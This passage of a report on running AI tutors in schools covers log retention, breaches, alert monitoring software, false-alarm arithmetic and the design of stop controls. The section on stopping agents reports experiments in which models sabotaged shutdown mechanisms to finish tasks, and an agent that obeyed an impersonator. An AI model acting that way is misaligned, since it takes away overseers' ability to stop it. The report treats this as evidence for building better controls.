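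A hold can also come from a lawsuit unrelated to the school. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered consumer accounts and the standard API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September.

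For about four months, a school vendor that used the ordinary interface could delete a pupil's chat from its own database while OpenAI still held the model's replies. Any promise that the chat was gone everywhere would have been false. A contract should therefore require the vendor to tell the school when a court order prevents the vendor or a subprocessor from deleting data on schedule.

### The PowerSchool breach

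In December 2024, a hacker used a stolen login to copy data from PowerSchool, whose software many North American schools use for enrolment and grades. Prosecutors later said more than 60 million students were affected. The Toronto District School Board warned that the breach might involve records of students who had attended as far back as 1985. PowerSchool paid a ransom in the hope that the hacker would destroy the data, but in May 2025 extortionists contacted individual school districts with samples of it.

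The breach involved ordinary school records, not chatbot transcripts. A breach of transcripts could be worse, because children may write to a chatbot tutor about their health, families or friends. Once the school and its vendor have both deleted a conversation, a later breach of their systems cannot expose it.

In its investigation, the security company CrowdStrike found that somebody had used the same stolen login in August and September 2024. It could not determine whether that person had taken student data, because the relevant logs did not go back far enough. PowerSchool's customers would have been better off if more of the old content had been deleted and access records had been kept longer.

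### A retention schedule

The schedule below sets separate retention periods for an American school district, because with a single period for all "AI logs" the school would either keep children's messages too long or lose access and configuration records too soon. No law prescribes these exact figures, and the district's lawyer should check them against state rules.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
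|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations, with retrieved passages and filter scores | Six months | Most complaints should arrive while the transcript still exists |
| Access log, without message text | Two years from each entry | Staff may discover a breach or an improper search long after the conversation has gone |
| Configuration log, without pupils' data | The length of the contract plus three years | It takes little space and reveals nothing about a child |
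| Incident file | Three years after the case closes, or longer if state law requires | Appeals, repeat incidents and late claims |
| Anything under a legal hold | Until the lawyer releases it | The hold overrides the other periods |

A district can decide how long to keep conversations by looking at how long past complaints took to arrive. Suppose that, of 40 past complaints about online services, 22 arrived within 30 days of the event, 34 within 90 days, 39 within six months and all 40 within a year. The next table combines these invented figures with the district described earlier, in which 10,000 pupils produce 200,000 exchanges each school day.

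| Period for conversations | Complaints for which the transcript would still exist | Exchanges stored at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 of 40 | About 4 million |
| 90 days | 34 of 40 | About 12 million |
| Six months | 39 of 40 | About 22 million |
| One year | 40 of 40 | 36 million |
| No deletion, after six years | 40 of 40 | 216 million |

Extending retention from 30 to 90 days would preserve 12 more transcripts and add 8 million stored exchanges. Extending it from six months to a year would preserve one more transcript and add 14 million exchanges. A district with these figures could reasonably choose 90 days or six months, depending on how serious the late complaints were. It would have little reason to choose a year, and never deleting exchanges would break the COPPA rule for pupils under 13.

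The district has to keep the access log longer than the conversations, so that it can still find out who opened a conversation on the last day before it was deleted. The 180-day minimum in the teachers' unions' standard would not cover a stolen login that went unnoticed for a year.

Under this schedule, the girl's conversation of 5 October would remain until 5 April. When the letter arrives on 9 November, the school copies the conversation, the note about the wrestler, the filter score and the October settings into an incident file. It also searches other pupils' conversations for similar advice, which it can do only while those conversations exist. Any test recordings that the vendor makes from the girl's messages belong in the incident file too, with the same deletion date. Otherwise, a copy could remain in an engineer's test folder after the school and the vendor have deleted theirs.

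In many states, the time limit for some claims by a child starts only when the child turns 18, although claims against public bodies often have shorter deadlines. The possibility of a late lawsuit justifies keeping the incident file on a serious complaint for years, but it does not justify keeping every pupil's conversations until adulthood.

### What pseudonyms and zero retention give up

A vendor can replace each pupil's name with a code and store the key that links codes to names separately. An engineer could then examine faults without knowing which pupils' conversations were involved, and a thief who took only the transcripts would find it harder to identify anyone. The school could still look up the girl's code after her mother's complaint.

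The transcript is still an education record because the school can look it up. FERPA counts information as identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community could link it to a particular student. Even without a name, a line such as "my brother wrestles for the school and my mum teaches chemistry" would identify the girl to many of the staff. FERPA lets schools release de-identified student data with codes for education research, but only if nobody can use the codes to identify the students.

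If the vendor destroys the key, the transcripts become safer but much less useful. The school can still count how often the tutor recommended skipping meals, but it can't find the girl's conversation or show it to her mother. It also can't tell whether one child received such advice five times, or contact the other children who received it.

Zero retention goes further and leaves no transcript. A conversation that disappears when the session ends is hard to describe as "maintained" in the sense used in *Owasso*. But the school also loses evidence that might have cleared it. If the tutor had actually told the girl to eat breakfast and her mother had misunderstood her, nobody could prove it.

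If a school kept only the conversations that the moderation filter flags, it would lose the evidence of what the filter missed. This compromise would greatly reduce the amount of stored data and preserve many of the most alarming exchanges. But the vendor would have deleted the girl's conversation that evening, because it scored just below the threshold.

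## Does anyone read the logs?

A district that keeps conversations for six months, as in the schedule above, holds about 22 million exchanges at a time. If each takes a minute to read, 200 full-time staff would need about a year to read them all. No district will pay for that, so no person will read most of what it stores.

Having a log, reading it and acting on it are separate steps, as the 12-year-old's case shows. The vendor had a record of the breakfast advice within seconds. Her teacher opened it the next day, perhaps without reading to the end. Nobody acted on it until her mother wrote five weeks later.

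### What schools and hospitals do with AI logs

There is little direct evidence. Researchers have surveyed teachers about monitoring software, tested dashboards that summarise pupils' chats, and counted the tasks clinicians ask AI tools to do. None of the studies discussed below measured how often staff open stored AI conversations without being prompted by a researcher or a complaint.

The closest evidence from schools is a pilot of Colleague AI, a classroom platform, in Washington State. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, followed 21 teachers and more than 600 students for seven weeks. The teachers could open full chat logs, but they also had a short AI-written summary of each conversation and a list of the class's most common questions. They rated more than 140 summaries for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and usefulness. Half needed no changes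 on any of these criteria, and only four had several problems on more than one criterion.

These teachers read the summaries because the study asked them to. The researchers paid them and expected them to spend five to ten hours a week on the whole project, including meetings and lesson planning. Another four teachers signed up but withdrew at the start for lack of time. Four of the nine authors also work for Colleague AI. The pilot therefore shows that teachers can use summaries when they have time set aside for it, but not how many would read them in an ordinary week.

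A summary can also leave out something important. Only about two-thirds of the summaries got full marks for completeness. Teachers found them less informative when a student's messages were very short or unrelated to the lesson, and the software had difficulty describing students who were frustrated with the AI. In its reports on individual students, the software tended to describe curious students who spent their time testing what the AI could do as less engaged and in need of academic support. A safety incident may well consist of one short, off-topic question, so a school that relies on summaries should check how they handle such messages.

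Dashboard designers mostly assume that nobody will read the transcripts. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) calls reading full chat logs for many students unrealistic at scale and gives instructors an overview of each session instead. Teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted to see who was struggling and which step of a worksheet each student had reached, without excessive monitoring or more information than they could use. A dashboard built to meet these teaching needs might show that nine students are stuck on common denominators but not that the tutor told another student to skip lunch.

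Teachers may also have few student conversations to look at. Government Technology reports that Stanford researchers analysed usage logs from the platform SchoolAI in bulk and found that regular users focus more on productivity tools for themselves and less on chatbots for students.

Hospitals offer better evidence of what logs are useful for, but still not of how often anyone reads them. Duke University's health system runs Scout, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 6,700 hours. Instead, a physician led the development of a set of labels using 500 randomly chosen prompts, and a language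 model then labeled all 46,485 distinct prompts. The researchers were studying what clinicians used Scout for, not whether its answers had harmed anyone.

Yeh and colleagues describe two faults, both of which Duke's staff found by testing the product rather than reading its logs. In one, the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write notes could see the mistake, which they caught before the task went into clinical use. Similarly, a technician who reads a thousand tutoring transcripts for a school might miss a wrong explanation of photosynthesis that a biology teacher would notice at once.

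The other fault could in principle have let Scout answer without any supporting evidence. After finding it, the team added a form inside the product for reporting errors, because use had grown and they could no longer sort problems quickly enough through informal messages. They also check widely shared prompts more closely. A prompt approved for the whole health system gets continuing automated fact-checking and audits by a language model, and major findings go to a governance committee. By the end of the study, two of 752 saved prompts had reached that stage. For the rest, Duke relied on individual clinicians and small teams to check the output.

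Using the logs also revealed errors in them. Yeh and colleagues had to discard 1,706 of 82,171 records, mostly because events appeared twice or the data seemed to be in the wrong fields. A second export, made for another purpose, contained 101 fewer users than the first. These errors are small for a study of adoption, but an investigator could be looking for one of the missing users. A district that first opens its export on the day of a serious complaint will discover such problems when it most needs accurate records.

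### What happens to logs in other fields

Other organisations kept logs long before schools had chatbots, and their experience is a rough guide to where things go wrong.

American federal agencies had trouble with the first step, keeping logs. In August 2021, the White House ordered them to record and retain detailed logs of activity on their computer systems, and gave them two years to reach the highest of four levels. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that only three of 23 agencies had done so. Seventeen were still at the bottom level, "not effective". Agencies cited a shortage of skilled staff and technical difficulties. A school with an AI tutor has an easier job, because the vendor does the recording, while the agencies had to cover thousands of systems, old and new. The auditors graded the ability to keep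 logs, so an agency could have reached the top level even if its employees read little of what it kept.

Hospitals have found ways to review access logs without having a person read every entry. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) matched a log of accesses to patients' records at the University of Michigan with other hospital data, such as appointments. A patient's appointment with a doctor explained why that doctor had opened the file. The method explained more than 94 per cent of the entries. In a log of 100,000 entries, that would leave fewer than 6,000 for a person to review, and most of those would probably be legitimate too.

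A school could do the same with its own access log. It could check who opened each transcript against class lists, then review only the visits by staff who do not teach the pupil. The method would not work on the conversations themselves, because a timetable cannot explain why a tutor recommended skipping breakfast.

Acting on an access log can greatly reduce repeat violations. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees of an academic medical centre whom a monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without authorisation. About half received an email warning. Some 2 per cent of those warned did it again, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. The system had flagged both groups, so the difference came from the email. But these were adults breaking a rule they knew, and a warning is a much less obvious response to a child who has told a chatbot that she feels worthless.

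Police departments have more body-camera footage than supervisors can watch, so some of them require random checks. If 20 officers each record three hours in a shift, a supervisor who watches one half-hour recording sees less than 1 per cent of the footage. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2019 that police supervisors were not completing all the random reviews that department policy required. The comparison with schools is imperfect because police reviews check on employees, while a school that reads tutoring logs is mostly reading what children wrote.

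In computer security, staff sometimes read an alert and still make the wrong decision. In late 2013, hackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Target's detection software had issued an alert before the hackers began extracting the data, but the company later acknowledged that its security team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

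*99% False Positives* (2022) suggests one reason for such decisions. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that analysts dismiss are technically correct. The software has found what it was looking for, but the cause is legitimate, such as an administrator running a routine job. With only a few dozen participants, the study can't establish how common this is. Unlike a principal who gets an alert at dinner, security analysts handle alerts as their main job and can usually reverse a mistake by reconnecting a computer.

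### Software that reads everything

Many American schools pay for software to monitor students' online activity because people cannot read all of it. *Hand in Hand* reports surveys that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, ran between June and August 2025. Of 806 teachers, 89 per cent said their school monitored students' online activity, as did 87 per cent of students. Only half of parents knew of any monitoring at their child's school. Among teachers at monitored schools, 39 per cent said it continued outside school hours and 29 per cent said it extended to students' personal devices.

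Some of this software now scans conversations with chatbots. Securly, the filtering company whose tool blocks Google's AI summaries, analysed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that about one in five involved cheating, self-harm, bullying or other problematic behaviour, and about one in 50 raised a possible concern about violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. A later edition, Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*, covers 1,454 districts.

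Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* reports that one in 50 conversations was flagged, meaning that the company's AI monitoring identified it as *potentially* involving a safety concern. An unknown share of these will have been false alarms, such as essays about *Hamlet*. Securly also sells the software, so a high figure, within limits, is good advertising.

One in 50 of the 1.2 million conversations was flagged, which is about 24,000, or roughly 18 per district over 12 weeks. That workload looks small because the average district had only about 920 conversations in that time. At the same rate, a district with 100,000 conversations a week would have 2,000 flags every week.

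Lawrence, Kansas, is the best-documented case of how staff handle such flags. In November 2023, the school district began using Gaggle, which uses AI to search students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying and violence, and alerts the school. Within weeks it had sent nearly 190 alerts to principals and other administrators, many outside school hours, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has inundated district*. The superintendent told the school board that the launch had not been as seamless as he had hoped. He and a board member said staff had not had enough training and were overwhelmed.

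The Associated Press later obtained the district's data through a public-records request and found more than 1,200 alerts in ten months (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance*, 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. They judged the rest, a little over 400, to be real issues, which is a better record than critics of the software sometimes imply. The data don't show how many troubled students Gaggle missed.

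Gaggle sometimes acted before anyone at the school had looked at the files. It deleted photography students' pictures from their Google Drives because it had flagged them as nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the alarm was false. Without those copies, Gaggle would have deleted the only evidence of its mistake. The district said it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

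### Why rare emergencies produce so many false alarms

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose students in a district hold 100,000 sessions a week with an AI tutor, which is two per school day for each of 10,000 students. Ten of the sessions are urgent, meaning that an adult should step in the same day. A detector catches 90 per cent of the urgent sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

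true alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers have to open about 1,009 flagged conversations a week to find nine urgent ones. At five minutes each, this takes 84 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. One other urgent conversation produces no alert, so reviewers would miss it even if they opened every flagged one.

The district could instead spend almost the same time reading 1 per cent of all sessions, chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains any of the ten urgent ones is

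1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about 10 per cent. In nine weeks out of ten, the readers would put in 83 hours and see no emergency.

| What staff read | Sessions per week | Hours | Urgent sessions they would find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with 1% false alarms | 1,009 | 84 | 9 |
| Alerts, with 0.1% false alarms | 109 | 9 | 9 |
| A random 1% | 1,000 | 83 | 0.1 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 8,333 | 10 |

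The second row shows that cutting false alarms saves far more work than any other improvement. But the row's assumption that the detector still catches nine is optimistic. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score needed to trigger an alert, which also makes the software miss more real cases. The girl's message scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have caught it, along with an unknown number of harmless questions about fitness.

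Reading a random sample of sessions helps show how the tutor normally behaves. If the tutor gives poor advice about food in 2 per cent of sessions, a random 1,000 will contain about 20 examples, and even 150 will very probably contain at least one. A self-harm detector would flag few of them, because the student has said nothing alarming and the fault is in the tutor's reply. A district could therefore use alerts to look for students in danger and a small random sample to check the tutor. At five minutes each, 150 sessions take 12 and a half hours to read, and the district doesn't have to do this every week.

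In Lawrence, about a third of the alerts were real issues, compared with less than 1 per cent in this example. The two figures are compatible because officials in Lawrence were counting any issue that deserved attention, not just emergencies. The share of alerts that are genuine is

share = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of sessions with a real issue, s is the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. With s at 90 per cent and f at 1 per cent, the share reaches a third when p is about 0.55 per cent, or 550 sessions in 100,000. So the same detector can look fairly accurate or nearly useless depending on what the district counts as a success. A vendor that advertises "90 per cent accuracy" has left out most of what a district needs to estimate the workload.

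### When a school acts on an alert

In 2022, 65 per cent of teachers said they were responsible for following up on alerts from monitoring software, but only 31 per cent had received guidance on using the systems securely (Education Week, 2022). The same year, 44 per cent of teachers said that monitoring had led to police contacting students (CDT, *Hidden Harms*, 2022).

A family in Arizona is suing over an alert that a school read and acted on within an hour. A student at Marana High School was at home before school, using his school laptop to draft an email about a bad grade. He typed several jokes and deleted each one. The last was a mock threat to shoot up the school, which he read aloud to his mother in a silly voice. Gaggle had already captured the draft. The principal called with a screenshot, and the mother explained what had happened. The school suspended the boy anyway, although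 he had no disciplinary record and had never sent the email.

The log in this case accurately recorded the words the student typed, but not the voice in which he read them, and the school gave little weight to the fact that he had deleted them. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, thinks the student has a strong case because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have only limited power to punish off-campus speech. The district argues that using a school laptop and account makes speech "on campus" wherever the student is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which supports the family, says that rule would leave students who depend on school devices with no private place to write. Wealthier students could avoid it by using their own laptops.

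The case was still pending in September 2026. Dunn places it in a state court, but EFF (2025) addressed its brief to the federal district court in Arizona. If the district's argument succeeds, a school could presumably treat anything a student types to the school's AI tutor outside school hours as something said in class.

In Lawrence, nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. They allege that Gaggle carries out searches without any suspicion of wrongdoing and violates their freedom of expression. Several of them worked on student newspapers, whose confidential material the software could also scan. They also allege that Gaggle often intercepted students' requests for mental health help before they reached a teacher, counsellor or parent. No court has yet decided whether this last claim is true. If it is, a system meant to bring troubled students to an adult's attention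 sometimes interfered with their own requests for help.

The Lawrence Times reported in October 2025 that the district had stopped using Gaggle during the case. The district then replaced it with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the switch. Student journalists asked for the contracts and emails about the new product and waited months. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge found the district had not acted in good faith and, in summer 2026, ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. That ruling concerned the state's open-records law. A jury trial on whether the monitoring itself was lawful is due in January 2027.

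The consequences were more severe in Tennessee, where a 2023 law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. That August, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over messages she sent friends through a chat function tied to her school email, which Gaggle monitored. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother accepts that the comments were wrong but says the context showed they were not a threat.

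Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended. He told the Associated Press that its purpose is to find early warning signs and intervene before police become involved, and that he wished the school had treated the incident as "a teachable moment". He has a point, since Gaggle did not write the Tennessee law or decide to call the police. But a company that sells alerts to thousands of schools can expect some to overreact, and state law may leave a school no choice.

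### Have the alerts saved lives?

Educators who use the software say it has. The claim is plausible, because a student may write a suicide note in a school document at midnight, when no teacher is looking, and an alert could bring somebody to the house in time. If the nine true alerts a week in the example led to even one rescue a year, many parents would think the 84 hours a week worthwhile. The hundreds of alerts in Lawrence that officials judged to be real may have included such cases.

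It is much harder to establish how many lives the alerts have saved. A company can count the alerts that led a school to contact a family, but even without an alert, some of those students would have told a friend or would not have harmed themselves. Researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without the software, and suicide is rare enough that a small comparison would reveal little. If ten in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year, a district of 10,000 would lose one student a year on average. Even if the software prevented half of these deaths, researchers could not detect the effect by comparing two such districts over a few years.

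Researchers could learn more from how many alerts a person read, how quickly they read them, how many alerts led to a conversation with the student, and how many of those students turned out to need help. Schools already have most of this information. Lawrence's figures became public only because journalists asked for them, and they cover only the share of alerts that officials dismissed.

### What students do when they know the school is watching

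Monitoring may also change what students write. The survey for CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021) included 420 high school students. According to the California School Boards Association (CSBA), 58 per cent of those at monitored schools agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew the school was monitoring what they did online. In 2022, CDT found that about half of students were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being watched, as were more than six in ten students with a learning difference or physical disability.

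The fall from 58 per cent to about half does not show a trend, because the two surveys worded the question differently. The earlier survey had at most 420 respondents, so its figure is also uncertain by about five percentage points either way. More importantly, students were describing their own behaviour, and nobody compared what they wrote with what similar students wrote at unmonitored schools. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, and students may be more guarded with a chatbot than with a shared document, or less guarded if they forget that someone could be reading.

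Adults in the same 2021 research were more favourable. Government Technology reports that 66 per cent of teachers and 62 per cent of parents thought the benefits of monitoring outweighed the privacy concerns. But 57 per cent of teachers and 61 per cent of parents also worried that the information could do harm if taken out of context or used in disciplinary cases. These views are consistent, since a parent can want the school to notice a suicidal message without wanting it to suspend a boy for a deleted joke.

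Self-censorship also makes the detector less useful. Suppose half of the ten students with an urgent problem don't mention it to the school's tutor. The detector then finds four or five of the ten instead of nine, while the false alarms stay at about 1,000. The students who keep quiet may tell nobody, or ask a chatbot on their own phone. If a school punishes students for what its software finds, other students will probably hide their problems from it.

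### Are unread logs worth keeping?

A district might reasonably ask why it should store millions of children's messages if hardly anyone reads the logs. One answer is that most records are kept for occasions nobody can predict. A hospital keeps notes on thousands of routine appointments because it may need one of them later and doesn't know which.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical health system that uses an AI assistant to draft visit summaries and follow-up plans. When the safety team later suspects that the assistant contributed to gaps in patients' follow-up care, it needs the configuration log for the affected visits, but reading that log every morning before then would have wasted the team's time.

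Duke uses its logs this way as part of normal practice. Every use of a saved Scout prompt leaves a record with the response and its citations, so if staff find a defect in the prompt, they can identify the users it may have affected. They can also retest the prompt after a model change. Staff can do both without having read the records beforehand.

The same holds for the school. When the mother's letter arrives, staff need to open only one conversation, which takes five minutes, before searching for similar advice to other students. A complaint works like an alert that somebody has already checked, and receiving it takes the school very little effort. But complaints come late, and many never come. If the girl had not told her mother, or her mother had not written, the advice would have stayed in the log until the vendor deleted it.

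A school whose logs go unread therefore has reason to keep them for a limited time and make them searchable, but not to tell parents that it "monitors" its AI tutor. That word can also mislead students. A child who types that she wants to hurt herself may believe that a teacher will see it, especially if the school has warned the class that it records everything. If nobody reads the logs unless someone complains, the school should say so plainly on the chat screen and tell students whom they can contact instead.

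## How should the controls be designed so that staff can use them?

The person a school names on the chat screen needs controls that work both during and outside school hours. Most staff will use them once or twice a year, in a hurry and without the manual. A district should therefore have the people who would use the controls in an incident test them before it signs the contract.

### A specification and its tests

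A district could attach the requirements below to a contract. The targets are proposals, since research has not established how quickly a school's controls need to work.

| Capability | Minimum requirement | Test before signing | Proposed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The district exports conversations and access records itself; the vendor supplies the prompts, model versions and filter scores | A colleague who has not seen the script reconstructs a week-old test conversation | District's records in four hours, complete incident file in two working days |
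| Replay | The vendor plays back a recorded conversation with the tools replaced, and reruns it in bulk | District staff watch a test mailbox during the playback | Playback in two working days, 150 reruns in five, no messages sent |
| Disabling | One authorised person turns off one function for every student and leaves the rest running | Staff turn off chat while test students have it open on a laptop and a phone | 15 minutes from decision to verified shutdown, at any hour |
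| Rollback | The vendor undoes an agent's changes without undoing anyone else's | The agent changes 40 test grades, a teacher edits a few, and the vendor reverses the agent's work | Four working hours, no later edit lost |

Industry practice offers some support for this way of measuring the disabling target. In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft asks developers to describe how features can be turned off and how long the change takes to reach all endpoints, according to *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt AI systems (Perez, 2026). A district can ask any vendor for that figure.

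Staff should time a change from when somebody with authority decides to make it until a student's device, not just the console, confirms it. They should also record when the fault began and when somebody noticed it. Nian and colleagues propose a similar measure for audits, the time from a violation to the finding that it happened.

For the logging test, a staff member plants 20 details in a scripted conversation, such as a false age in the tutor's memory and a message that should trigger an alert. If a colleague can recover 18 of them from the log, the record is 90 per cent complete. But the district should treat the field that records who approved the chat as pass or fail, because without that field it cannot check whether its approval rule was followed.

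The deputy head who would be on call should flip the switch in the demonstration, although vendors usually prefer to give it themselves. She should have no more training than she would get in practice. She should do it five times, and the district should judge the vendor on her slowest attempt.

### Who may stop the tutor, and who must hear about it

In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez tells the story to show that a stop system can fail even when anyone present has the authority to use it.

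Perez also examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the system. Somebody could have stopped it with existing means in 340 of those cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it required was missing, usually the legal or institutional authority (506 cases). For systems that act on their own, the technical means was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Two language models did the first round of coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible only about 60 per cent of the time. Perez then resolved the differences. Because the database collects things that went wrong, its rates do not carry over to schools. The findings do suggest that a district should establish both who has the authority to stop the tutor and whether the switch works.

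| Action | Who may do it | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the tutor for one class | The class's teacher | The school's AI contact |
| Turn off one function for a school | The principal, a deputy or the person on call | Teachers at the school and the vendor |
| Stop everything in the district | Any of five named people, acting alone | All principals, the help desk and the vendor |
| Turn a function back on after an incident | Two people together | Everyone who heard about the stop |

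These proposed rules make it easier to stop the system than to restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the harm, while a mistaken stop makes some students miss part of a lesson. Some stops will be needless, and the district should not reprimand anyone who made one in good faith, or the next person will hesitate to stop the system.

Staff should not try to stop an agent by telling it to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. In experiments that Perez cites, some models instead sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, and most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The experiments used artificial situations, so they show that models can resist shutdown but not how often they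 do.

Perez recommends controls that the agent cannot alter, such as revoking the credentials (passwords or digital keys) that let it use other systems. This suits schools well because a district can revoke an agent's access to the district's mail system even when the vendor's office is closed. California IT in Education's checklist covers whether a tool keeps its credentials between sessions. If it does, signing the user out may leave the agent running.

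### One emergency stop or many switches?

Vendors have a reasonable case against giving every school dozens of switches. Engineers have to build each one, test it at every release and answer questions about it. Ten on-off switches also have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million, so a school could easily choose one that nobody has tried. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorted 772 real configuration problems into four root causes, including components that did not work together and people misunderstanding what a setting meant.

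More switches also make the right one harder to find. Xu, Pandey and Klemmer (2016), in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems*, analysed a sample of questions that administrators had asked on a technical help site. In the largest group, 39 per cent, people were still looking for a way to do what they wanted, while only a third of the questions concerned errors. This was a 2013 student project about server software, but a school technician with forty AI settings would have much the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues suggest separate interfaces for professionals and everyone else.

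Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible combinations, but a vendor needs to test only six well-chosen ones to try every pair of switches in all four of its possible states. These tests could miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once, but they would catch many of the ordinary conflicts between switches.

Vendors often already have part of what these controls need, which reduces the cost of adding them. Google released its Gemini tab on the web a week before releasing it on phones, so it could evidently control the two separately. But a switch built for a one-week launch may break if a school leaves it off for a year, and maintaining it costs money. Speed is a weaker objection than cost, because Nian and colleagues' software took only about eight milliseconds to check and record a tool call.

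A district could reasonably settle for one emergency stop and about six switches that the vendor promises to test at every release. The switch names should describe what people see, such as "Open-ended chat" or "Messages to families". Detailed settings can go on a second page. If staff cannot tell within five minutes which function is at fault, they should use the emergency stop and restore the unaffected functions afterwards.

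Some faults don't require a full shutdown. The *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes a "containment ladder" from IBM. The first step is to limit how often an agent can use its tools, the next is to isolate sensitive resources, and a kill switch is reserved for critical cases. A school could first limit an agent to a few emails an hour, then let it write drafts but not send them, and finally cut off its access. Each step needs its own test, so a small school may be better off with just the last two.

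### How long new functions should wait

Keeping new functions off until somebody approves them takes staff time. OpenAI published sixteen dated entries in its release notes in about seven weeks this autumn. Reading and discussing each entry for half an hour would take eight hours in total for this one product.

The district can save much of that time by letting security fixes and small repairs through automatically. A named person would have 30 days to decide on everything else, and any function still undecided after that would stay off. This process would also delay useful functions, so that person should review captions and other accessibility features first.

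### Opening a student's conversation

Teachers have an obvious reason to read their own class's tutoring sessions. The district could require anyone outside the class, and anyone searching across many students, to state a reason and get a second person's approval. Hospitals have long experience with rules like this and how they fail.

Many hospital systems let staff open a record without the usual permission in an emergency, known as "breaking the glass". Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied one hospital's access logs and found that staff used this kind of access too often for it to count as an exception. Nobody could feasibly check the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened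 about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

Staff who are asked for a reason do not always give a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined what staff at two Saudi hospitals entered when they overrode a warning about a drug. They chose no reason for 37.7 per cent of the overrides. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed themselves, 68 per cent were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

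A school could ask staff requesting access for a complaint or alert number instead of a long written justification. The second approver would then see which case the request concerns, and would approve access to one student's conversations for particular dates. In the 12-year-old's case, those dates might be October and early November.

The approver may be asleep when a child is in danger, so a counsellor must be able to open the conversation without approval. The software should notify the approver immediately, and the two should discuss it on the next working day. If staff use this emergency route for more than one opening in ten (also a proposed threshold), the ordinary route is probably too slow and the district should fix it.

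Quick follow-up matters. In the hospital trial that cut repeat snooping from 40 to 2 per cent, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai sent the warning on the night of the violation. Employees who got no warning committed 326 further violations, 88 of them within ten days, before a monthly review would have caught their first violation. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals.

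### Alerts that somebody can act on

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates factories and refineries, where operators must respond to alarms before a fault causes an explosion. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

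Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guide that recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. That figure is for people whose job is to watch the plant, so it is probably too high for staff with other duties, such as a school counsellor who also sees students.

The district should therefore decide how many alerts its staff can handle before the vendor sets the threshold. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes such an "alert budget" for intensive care. If the software scores patients 120 times a day and the nurses will accept two alerts a day, at most 1.7 per cent of the scores can trigger an alert.

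A counsellor with one free hour a day can read 12 alerts at five minutes each, or 60 a week. The detector in the earlier example produced about 1,009 alerts a week, which would take 17 such counsellors to read. The district can pay for more staff time, or raise the threshold and accept that the software will miss more students. It should put that choice in writing, because otherwise an overworked counsellor will end up making it by leaving alerts unopened.

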